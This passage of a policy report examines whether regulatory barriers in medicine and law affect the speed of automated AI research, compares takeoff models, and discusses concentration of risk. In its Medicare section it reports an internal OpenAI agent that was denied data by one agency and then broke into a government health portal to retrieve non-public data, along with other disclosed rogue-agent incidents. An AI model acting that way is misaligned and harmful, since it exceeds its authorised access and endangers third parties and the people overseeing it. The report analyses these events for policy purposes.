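By these figures, most chips are already used for research, and few of the others serve regulated customers. In the earlier allocation example, barriers would therefore probably give research a very small gain at first, which lost revenue could later reverse. If research had 70 of 100 units, for example, one unit freed by a barrier would raise it to 71, but it would end up with 68.6 if the company's total then fell in proportion to its customers' use.

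*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government set danger thresholds for automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have a reason to shift computing power and staff away from that research and into serving customers, building new applications or making AI safer. Like the strong claim, the proposal assumes that chips and people can move fairly easily between research and customers. It also needs customers who want the extra capacity, and barriers in medicine and law would leave fewer of them.

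### How far AI research is automated

AI already writes most of the code at some leading companies, including about 90% of Anthropic's internal code, according to a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Kwon and Casper cite. But writing code is only part of research, and someone still has to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. If a researcher spends 30% of the week writing code and AI takes over 90% of that, it frees 27% of the week.

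The share of research that Claude leads, 26% in September, is therefore more informative than the share of code. OpenAI had aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September. Its count of about three agent-workdays for every human workday doesn't show whether it met that goal, because a day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a day of a researcher's.

Fist and colleagues divide the necessary abilities into software engineering and "research taste", the judgment about which experiments are worth trying. The evidence is better for engineering. METR, an organization that tests AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks models can complete, measured in the time a human would need. According to METR's data in January 2026, that length was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a task length of one hour today would grow to about 3.3 hours in a year and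 eight hours in 21 months.

Engineering tasks on a test tend to be tidier than real work, but Anthropic has found similar progress on a task from its own business. Its researchers have long asked each new model to speed up the training of AI models. Recent models do much better than humans given the same amount of time.

Evidence on research taste is thinner. Over eight months, Anthropic's models quickly improved on open-ended problems from its technical staff's work. These problems had no clear specification, and the model had to think of several approaches and choose among them. Anthropic chose the problems and published the results itself, and it has an interest in showing progress.

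In one experiment, Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on the same open problem in AI safety. They had five to seven days to propose and test hypotheses, which is real research rather than a programming exercise. The models reached 97% on the project's measure of improvement, and the humans reached 23%. But two people are a very small comparison group, and the problem came with a score that the models could use to check whether an idea had worked. Many research questions have no such score, including which problem to study next.

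### Whether progress has sped up

If automation were making AI research much faster, models should be improving faster too. As of August 2026, Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend of improvement, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration.

Epoch AI has since reported, in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its index of AI capability, above the earlier trend. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain over the previous record of 169 equals about four months of progress at that rate. This weakens the claim that the trend has not changed, though one model is not enough to establish a new trend.

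Even a clear acceleration in AI progress would not show that automation caused it, because companies have also been buying far more chips. Steady progress would be just as hard to interpret, because automation might have little effect, or it might be compensating for improvements getting harder to find.

Fist and colleagues add that models might keep improving at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, without getting much better at messy tasks where nobody can say exactly what the right answer is. In that case, tests with checkable answers would exaggerate how close AI is to running a laboratory.

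### Why AI research came early

AI companies automated their own research sooner than hospitals automated diagnosis. According to the strong claim, this is partly because of barriers in medicine. But three features of AI research could explain it just as well, and all three would exist even if medicine had no barriers.

A computer can check many results in AI research, often within hours, such as whether code passes its tests or a training run got faster. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, and may never learn whether another would have worked better. Quick checking makes it cheaper to train a model on a task and safer to let the model do it unsupervised.

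Finance is a useful test of this explanation because it has strict rules but also many results that a computer can check. A trading program's profits, for example, are known within days. Finance adopted AI early, which suggests that being able to check results matters more than barriers do. But trading firms are also rich and have good data, which may explain some of the early adoption.

AI laboratories use the AI they own. A hospital has to choose a supplier, connect the software to its records and train its staff, and lack of expertise is one of the obstacles that British companies report most. An AI laboratory employs the people who built the model, who know its weaknesses, can repair it when it fails and can start using it before any customer does. The gap between 90% of the code at Anthropic and 33% of computing tasks in the wider economy suggests that this advantage matters, although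 the two figures measure different things. Computing tasks don't require a license in either place, so legal barriers can't explain the gap.

The payoff from AI research is also very large, because an improvement in how a company trains its models can benefit every product it sells. Kwon and Casper argue that competition makes such advantages too valuable to give up. A company with this incentive would put chips into research even if every hospital in the country wanted to buy them. People already spend more computing power on more valuable work. Claude conversations about the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those about the worst-paid third.

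The lack of friction inside AI companies surely helped too, but that is part of the weak claim and does not require anything to have moved from medicine to research.

The timing also fits the strong claim poorly. Licensing laws for doctors and lawyers changed little between 2023 and 2026, so they are unlikely to have caused AI companies to go from automating very little of their research to automating a good deal. AI use in health care also grew during those years. The share of health care businesses using AI to provide their services more than tripled between 2023 and 2025.

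A defender of the strong claim could answer that an old law blocks more as AI improves. A ban on prescribing by machines had no effect when no machine could prescribe, but it might block a large business now. The defender could also say that medicine and research could both expand while the total supply of chips grows, even if barriers were shifting a larger share to research. Both replies are reasonable, but the effect they describe should be starting about now, so it can't explain why AI research got ahead.

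## Models of takeoff: how much slower adoption changes the speed of AI progress

Medical and legal rules had little to do with why AI companies automated their own research early, but those rules could still affect how fast AI progresses from now on. The size of the effect depends on how strongly AI progress responds to extra computing power, and on how much of the funding for AI research comes from customers in regulated sectors. Economists and AI forecasters have built several models of takeoff that include the first factor, but only some include the second.

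### The common structure

Most of the takeoff models track the quality of AI software, *A*. One way to measure *A* is by the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given standard. If that requirement halves, *A* doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to train a system to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700.

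Software improves through research effort, *E*. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write the rate of improvement as

*dA/dt* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*.

The exponent *λ* measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at once. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves. More detailed models split research effort into human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments. In these models, adding more of one while the others stay fixed brings diminishing gains.

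Automation turns this into a loop, because once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. *E* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* varies with *A*^(*λ* − *β*). The outcome depends on the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*, which economists call the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows.

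Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The averages are 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and nothing else slows progress, it is ten times as fast after about 17 months as at the start.

The data behind this result are thin. In two of the three areas, the range of plausible values for *r* extends below 1. AI companies also bought many more chips in the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips, which would make the estimates too high. A *λ* of 1.40 is also surprising because it implies that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace. Halving both exponents would leave *r* unchanged, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast.

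AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. By their figures, a 1% improvement in software adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. If each extra point made research 15% more productive, the 1% improvement would raise research productivity by about 1%, just enough to sustain the acceleration.

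Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, over a period in which Claude's score rose by 16 points (1.09^16 ≈ 4). They think the engineers probably overestimated, but they also expect the gain per point to rise. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

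### Which models let customers pay for research

Only a model that connects AI companies' income to their compute can show the revenue effect.

Tom Davidson built an early detailed model of AI takeoff in 2023. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later paper he wrote with Tom Houlden, the model covered all the inputs to AI progress, including hardware research and rising spending on compute, as well as the period when AI can do only part of the work. In the model, spending on AI is a share of world output, so a richer economy funds more research. But Davidson dated the takeoff by which tasks AI could readily perform, whether or not a licensing board would allow AI to perform them.

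Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links AI to the economy more closely. It combines a compute-based model of AI development with a model of economic growth in which investment responds to economic conditions. Automation across the economy raises output, some of which can fund further AI development. The model also includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to change investment quickly. These costs slow investment in general, so they differ from a law that keeps a finished AI system out of hospitals.

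Davidson's later work at Forethought, a research organization, concentrates on software. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Davidson and Houlden then estimate how fast and how far software could improve. Their main inputs are the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to research, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns to many researchers working at once. Because they ask what better software could achieve without more chips, their estimates don't depend on customer spending, and a ban on medical AI would not change them.

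The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from Kokotajlo's group, forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the "automated coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In the group's latest forecast, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes coding twice as fast and that the automated coder would make it 20 times as fast. The gain over unaided coding (the speed multiple minus one) would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19. He expects that gain to double every five months, so this would take about 21 months.

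The update also uses revenue to date the same milestone. A leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points its models have gained on Epoch AI's index. The forecasters guess how much such a company will earn when it has an automated coder, then use this trend to estimate when its models will be good enough to earn that much. They use revenue only as evidence of ability and take compute from a separate forecast. If a ban on medical AI cut revenue, this method could date the milestone later even though the ban had not changed what the models can do.

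All of the group's forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention. But the new version simulates training runs, so it can show what happens when a policy reduces the compute available. A user who knew how much a barrier changed research compute could enter the figure by hand, but the model doesn't calculate it.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which higher output finances further research. In a simple simulation where software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5% automated, growth still becomes infinite within six years, which in practice means that it accelerates until the model breaks down. Slides for an earlier version open with a quotation very close to the weak claim. It says that regulation could easily slow AI in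 medicine and law, but that automating AI research would be enough to start intense feedback.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the funding loop in the most detail. Better AI earns more money, which buys the compute and data used to improve AI further. They show that software progress can keep accelerating if the combined strength of the research loop and the economic loops is above 1. Their estimate of 9% per point implies a strength of about 0.6 for the research loop. If the economic loops added 0.5, an invented figure, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. If barriers then made income respond a quarter less strongly to better AI, the economic loops would add only 0.375 and the total would fall just below 1.

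A barrier that took 10% off an AI company's income at every level of AI ability would leave it with less compute, but would not change how strongly its income responds to better AI. A ban on unsupervised AI diagnosis would weaken that response, because the company could not charge for the improvement that made supervision unnecessary.

The economic loops also work more slowly than the research loop, and AI companies get most of their money from investors rather than customers. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues conclude, contrary to the strong claim, that if progress still requires more compute, "even minor frictions in model deployment will slow revenue growth" and further scaling.

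### How much time extra compute saves

An illustrative calculation shows how large a diversion would have to be to matter. Suppose the rate of AI progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, and that a given advance would otherwise take three years. With 5% more research compute, progress is about 2.5% faster and the advance comes about one month sooner. Doubling research compute makes progress 41% faster and saves a little over ten months.

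The exponent of 0.5 is a guess, so the table also gives the results if progress is strictly proportional to research compute.

| Extra research compute | Months saved out of 36, exponent 0.5 | Months saved out of 36, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 10.5 | 18.0 |

Barriers in health care could produce the 5% increase in the first row only on generous assumptions. By a very rough estimate from the usage data, they might free 3.5 of an AI company's 100 units of computing power. If the company already used 70 units for research and moved all 3.5 to research, its research compute would rise by 5%. To finish the three years of progress six months early at an exponent of 0.5, it would need 44% more research compute, or about 31 extra units, but it has only 30 units outside research.

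The calculation above holds compute constant apart from the diversion, but the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, or 5% in roughly two weeks. If research compute grew at the same rate, having 5% more of it throughout would complete the three years of progress only about 12 days sooner, because most of the progress would come late, when research was already moving fast.

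In the basic model with full automation, multiplying the rate of progress by 1.025 shortens the time to any given level by 2.4%. This holds whatever the value of *r*, so the feedback from better AI building better AI doesn't make the proportion any larger. The 17 months to a tenfold speed-up would become about 16.6.

Near the end of those 17 months, software quality would be doubling about every two weeks. A company less than two weeks ahead of its rival could then have software almost twice as good, even though both would reach any given level at nearly the same time.

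These effects are tiny compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and notes that one of them could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether the tasks AI can complete grow longer at an ever faster rate. Kokotajlo's group has since switched its emphasis to coding speed, partly to depend less on that parameter. Nobody could detect a one-month effect of medical regulation by comparing AI progress with a forecast that can be wrong by many years.

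### Would scarce compute stop a software takeoff?

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a thousand times as many AI researchers had to share the same chips, most of them might have to wait their turn.

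How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If *σ* is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress. In a standard formula where thinking and compute start out equally important and the amount of compute stays fixed, even infinitely many AI researchers could raise research output only about fivefold if *σ* is 0.7. The limit is twofold if *σ* is 0.5, and if it is zero, the extra researchers add nothing.

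Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* for leading AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. In their basic model, compute and labor are strong substitutes, so software could take off without more chips. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, their estimate of *σ* was about zero, and a software-only takeoff looked impossible. They had little data on wages and research compute, and in a later paper with Cunningham they describe these findings as inconclusive.

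The speed of AI progress therefore depends on whether researchers must test ideas at close to full scale. Companies already predict the behavior of large models from much smaller ones, and AI researchers might find better ways to do it. But some improvements help much only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when companies train with a lot of compute but fairly small ones otherwise. An AI researcher who tested such an idea with little compute might wrongly discard it.

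Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection by pointing out that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. Chan and colleagues doubt this is enough by itself. Suppose a useful experiment needs a hundredth of the chips in the largest training run. If algorithms become twice as efficient and a company uses the gain to train a better model on the same chips, a useful experiment still needs a hundredth of those chips, and the company can run no more experiments than before.

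Other limits could slow a takeoff even if chips were plentiful. Large training runs can last three months or more, and Kokotajlo's group found that allowing for retraining time made very fast takeoffs less likely. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that some research must happen in sequence, so even a huge number of AI researchers could not do it all at once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that efficiency only lets a company run more AI workers, so the AI must also become more capable to remove a bottleneck in tasks that still require humans.

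This dispute creates a problem for the strong claim. Diverted chips are most valuable to research if compute is the bottleneck. But in that case software cannot take off without more chips, and the pace over several years depends on who pays for them, so barriers that reduce AI companies' income would be most likely to slow research.

If compute is not the bottleneck, a takeoff could be over before lost income had much effect, but it would also be so short that diverted chips could save little time. The extra chips would still help by running more AI researchers. Even with the high *λ* of 1.40, though, 5% more AI researchers would shorten the 17 months by only about five weeks.

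### If most of the value comes from broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think a software-only takeoff is unlikely and expect AI to transform the economy by doing ordinary work. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they note that nobody has a good estimate of *σ* for AI research. They use 0.7, from a study of labor and capital in American manufacturing, and calculate that with this value a software takeoff would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, as they partly concede, but their figure falls between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

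They also argue that research contributes less to growth than people think. US labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and research and development accounted for about 0.4 percentage points, or 20%, of that growth. Much of the rest came from investment in equipment and buildings, better management and learning on the job. American employers spend about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor, so AI that does ordinary jobs has a far larger market than AI that does research.

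Erdil and Barnett expect AI progress to come mainly from building more computing infrastructure. As AI automates more work, the economy grows and has more output to reinvest. They don't trace how a hospital's payments reach an AI company's research budget, but their argument implies that barriers in large sectors slow AI research too. Suppose, for illustration, that barriers remove a fifth of the income that would have paid for compute, and research compute falls by a fifth as a result. With an exponent of 0.5, three years of progress would take about four months longer, while the 5% diversion saved only one month.

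Some of their forecast now looks wrong. They expected AI to take over a broad range of routine jobs before it could fully take over research, because researchers need to manage long projects, coordinate with people and handle equipment. They judged that only 6 of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform required abstract reasoning alone. AI research turned out to be easier to automate than medical research because almost all of it happens on computers. AI companies have automated a good deal of it, while most American businesses still don't use AI.

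The funding argument can hold even if the predicted order was wrong. AI companies earn a lot from coding, which needs no license, so barriers in medicine and law have cost them only some income so far. The loss could grow if they run out of unregulated customers and need revenue from hospitals, banks and courts to buy the next round of chips.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the feedback from better algorithms might take a few months, while the wider economic loops might take five to 20 years. If software takes off on its own, a hospital's refusal to buy AI in 2027 probably won't change the number of chips in time to matter. If it doesn't, progress depends on the slower loops, and friction in the wider economy has years to slow it.

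### Growth and capability as two kinds of takeoff

Economists often measure takeoff by economic output, and so expect a much slower one than AI researchers do. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a chain of tasks in which the slowest, or "weak links", hold back the rest. If a service takes ten one-hour tasks and AI does five of them instantly, the same workers can provide twice as much of it. Automating eight tasks allows five times as much, and automating nine allows ten times as much. The ninth task therefore adds five times the original output, more than the first eight add together.

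In this example, if the law reserves two of the ten tasks for licensed people, output can rise at most fivefold, however good the AI becomes. A barrier that seems harmless while AI can do only three tasks can become the main limit on growth once AI can do eight. Doctors' signatures and judges' reading time are weak links of this kind, but so are physical tasks that no law restricts.

Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model to American data. Their preliminary results suggest that output might be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that annual growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, where all technology improves as quickly as computer chips have. The blog's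 author expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than they assume.

We can't infer from these figures how capable AI will be in 2040. Chan and colleagues take a software takeoff seriously, but they say even superhuman AI might not speed up other technology much, because people would still have to run experiments, build supply chains and comply with regulation. Someone could therefore consistently forecast both a tenfold speed-up in AI research within two years and modest economic growth for a decade.

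Cunningham and colleagues show how AI research can advance even when adoption is slow. They distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and AI-driven research needs only the narrow ones. A rule that keeps AI out of clinics could limit its medical ability by depriving it of experience with patients, without making it any worse at improving training code.

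Barriers can therefore delay a takeoff in economic growth far more than a takeoff in AI capability. Suppose, as an illustration, that AI companies fully automate their research in January 2029 and progress becomes ten times as fast by June 2030. With an exponent of 0.5, a 5% increase or decrease in research compute would move the June 2030 date by about two weeks. If medical and legal rules keep AI from doing the last few tasks in their sectors until 2040, the growth that depends on those tasks arrives ten years after the technology. In 2021, Yudkowsky similarly predicted that bureaucracy would keep a takeoff from showing up in economic statistics.

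A delay in growth doesn't necessarily delay the dangers of AI by as much. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging a single link can break the whole chain. A hacker attacking a bank needs AI that is superhuman at only one thing, while the bank would have to automate nearly everything it does to double its output.

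AI capabilities can take off without a takeoff in economic growth only as long as AI research needs little money from the wider economy. If software progress fades and companies need many more chips to keep advancing, economic growth has to fund those chips. A barrier that holds back growth for ten years could then hold back AI research for much of that time.

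## Whether the risk ends up in fewer hands

Even if barriers in medicine and law barely change the speed of AI research, they may change who holds its risks. Risk concentration can mean that risk builds up where supervisors do not look, or that a few firms come to hold dangerous capabilities. Nobody has measured either for AI the way economists measured shadow banking. The evidence consists of company disclosures, employees' accounts to reporters, and scenarios. When a company admits that its own agent broke into a government website, we can believe it, but we learn little about how often such things happen. Anonymous employees may know a great deal, but outsiders can't check their accounts. Scenarios are useful for working out what follows from a set of assumptions, but not for judging how likely those assumptions are.

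### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it hacked into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

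After a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened. The company emailed the agency that runs Medicare 29 days later, using an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office and the government's cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after that.

A strict duty to report incidents could have shortened the 29 days, but not the 54, because a company can't report what it hasn't found. Even a regulator with access to all of OpenAI's logs would have had to find one run among billions.

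Health care is heavily regulated, but rules on medical AI govern the tools that hospitals and doctors choose to use, and nobody at Medicare chose this agent. A laboratory's agent could break into a health service even if that service had refused every AI product on the market.

The case shows that risk can build up where no supervisor is looking, but not that medical rules put it there. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the unauthorized access happened during internal training and evaluation, which the company would have carried out whatever the law said about AI in clinics. Researchers could show that saving capital was a motive for the bank conduits, whose losses came back to the banks, but nobody has shown that an AI company moved work in-house to escape rules on medical AI.

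Other disclosures suggest that the Medicare breach was not an isolated event. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September and set up a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It had flagged two as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). We can't turn that figure into a rate of harm, because many of the incidents may be trivial and a company that searches harder will find more of them.

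The reporting laws would miss some serious cases. In a report for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist and colleagues conclude that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had hacked other companies. Australia plans to go further. Its proposed AI regulator could penalize companies that don't "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A government review also suggested making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent one's own AI model from causing harm. The prime minister said the direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor but more serious ones were possible elsewhere.

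### The gap between internal and public models

The strongest model inside an AI company may be better than any it sells, and the models it sells may be better than anything a cautious hospital lets its doctors use. Sector barriers widen the gap between public models and hospital use. The gap between internal and public models is more relevant to whether capability is concentrating in a few firms.

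That gap seems to be large. More than two dozen sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. *Scoop*, a November report by Mills (2026), describes a debate over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some insiders want to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

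These two dozen worried sources work close to the models, but we can't infer from them what thousands of their colleagues think. Mathematics provides firmer evidence of the gap between internal and released models, since outsiders can check a proof. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. An Anthropic mathematician later used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Neither proof shows how much better the internal models are at hacking or persuasion.

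The gap is sometimes smaller. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work. It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the company had seen earlier in the year, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release.

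The gap depends on how long a company keeps a model to itself and how fast models are improving. At the earlier trend of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, a three-month delay would put a company about 3.5 points ahead of its customers. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, the same delay would put it 35 points ahead. The gap can therefore grow even if companies release models as promptly as they do now.

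### What keeps a model inside

Safety limits have delayed or restricted several models. OpenAI slowed Astra's release after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a broad release in September but initially limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Government action also caused delays. Export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept both models suspended for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026).

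A company might also keep a safe model internal because it is expensive to run. Suppose a new model costs ten times as much to run as the last one and is somewhat better at research. Few customers would pay ten times as much for help with a letter, but the company might run a thousand copies to work on its own training code. This is plausible, though the known delays mostly concern safety.

Competition gives AI companies reasons both to release their best models and to keep them private. Companies need to release good models to win customers, especially when they are trying to attract investors. But rivals can train their own models on a released model's answers, a practice called distillation. A company that uses its best model privately for a few months also gets a head start on the next one.

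Sector barriers probably add very little. OpenAI and Anthropic sell general models to hospitals and programmers alike, so a ban on AI diagnosis would give them a reason to postpone a release only by making it less profitable. If regulated customers would have supplied a tenth of a new model's income, for example, the other nine tenths would still be a strong reason to release it. Losing that tenth would change the decision only if the release was barely worthwhile to begin with.

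A liability barrier could matter more if it applies to the general model itself. A company that expects European patients to sue over a chatbot's advice might restrict or delay the chatbot for everyone in Europe, including programmers, while its own researchers keep using the unrestricted version.

### When capability becomes power

Fist and colleagues argue that a widening gap could give a leading company a lot of economic power, or an advantage in areas such as hacking and persuasion. They call these risks speculative and point to companies that abused their power. The Dutch East India Company gained a nutmeg monopoly in the 17th century by killing, enslaving or expelling most of the people of the Banda Islands. Purdue Pharma admitted crimes that included misleading regulators to sell more opioids.

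This history is evidence of how companies have used power, not of whether AI will give it to them. But the Purdue case is relevant to sector barriers, because prescription drugs are among the most tightly regulated products in the world. Approval rules and prescribing licenses gave limited protection against a company that controlled the information about its own drug. An AI company with a private model could have a similar advantage over its regulators.

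Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think slow diffusion limits how fast power can concentrate. In their framework, "AI as Normal Technology", AI's abilities matter less than the social and organizational bottlenecks between those abilities and their effects. Curl and colleagues apply the framework to law, where better models have not yet led to more reliable products because firms need time to change how they work. A company with the best legal model would still have to wait for judges to read its briefs, and in most US states it could not buy law firms.

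On this view, sector barriers help prevent concentration. They would matter more if AI companies kept their strongest models in-house and gave outsiders access only through products built for particular fields, an idea Mills describes. A company could then sell diagnoses or contracts without selling the model that produced them, and licensing and ownership rules would be among the few limits on how many industries it could enter.

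Slow adoption does much less to limit power that doesn't depend on customers. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal did not need anyone to adopt it. A private model is also especially valuable in a contest, where success depends on being better than the other side. Curl and colleagues make this point about lawsuits, and it applies at least as well to hacking. If defenders are slow to adopt AI, the company with the best model gains power over them faster.

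### Defenses that arrive late

People who develop vaccines and treatments have to wait for regulators, while attackers don't. If AI speeds up research but approval still takes as long as before, the public could be exposed to new dangers for longer. Fist and colleagues note that existing models can design working viral genomes and do much better than human virologists on questions about complex laboratory procedures. They worry about fields where nobody can build or deploy a defense in time, and where faster AI research would leave even less time.

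Suppose attackers will be able to make a certain virus in 24 months, and a vaccine started today needs 6 months to design and 24 to test and approve. The public is unprotected for 6 months. Now suppose automated AI research gives attackers the virus after 12 months and cuts the design time to one month. The vaccine arrives after 25 months, so the public is unprotected for 13 months. AI sped up both the attackers and the vaccine design, but the public is unprotected for more than twice as long because testing and approval did not speed up.

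Software is easier to defend because an AI company can give a new model to defenders first, so they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the model. The White House's 30-day early access arrangement allows for this. Fist and colleagues think repairing weaknesses in advance is much harder in biology.

The argument is sound, but it concerns drug approval more than rules on medical AI. Letting a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor's signature would not bring a vaccine any sooner. Some defenses, such as better air filters in public buildings, don't need a drug regulator's approval. Regulators can also move quickly, as they did when they authorized the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery. So the danger that defenses might arrive too late is a reason to prepare faster trials and emergency approvals rather than drop licensing rules across medicine.

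Defenders of caution reply that it prevents harm and gains time. It can certainly prevent harm. A faulty AI system could repeat the same mistake in every clinic that uses it, whereas a doctor's bad habit endangers patients at one practice. Giving AI agents access to a hospital's records also increases what a hacker or a misbehaving agent could reach.

It is less clear whether caution gives institutions more time. A hospital that moves slowly has longer to find out how a system fails before depending on it, but AI laboratories keep working in the meantime. At the rate METR measured, the length of the tasks that the newest models can handle grows eightfold during a 21-month hospital test, so the hospital finishes knowing a lot about an old system and rather little about the new ones. Both sides in this dispute are reasoning from how these delays work, without measurements of the harm that speed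 or caution has caused.

### The employees' letter and the case for pacing

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and soon passed 1,300. The signers wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

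Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and the signers included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. An early count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's. The signatures are good evidence that people who know the technology are seriously concerned, but weaker evidence about how fast research will accelerate, because the letter contains no data. Events have moved towards its premise, though. In September OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", and raised unresolved safety questions about AI that helps build its successors.

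The main argument for collective pacing is that a company loses by slowing down alone. If automated research were ten times as fast as today's, a company that paused for three months would fall behind by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. This makes the incentive to keep racing strongest when a pause would be most useful. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown may be necessary but that no laboratory can risk going first.

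The lawmakers who wrote three state AI safety laws have called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves rather than wait for governments (New York State Assembly, 2026). However, an agreement between competitors to slow down could conflict with antitrust law, as one of the letter's signers at OpenAI acknowledged.

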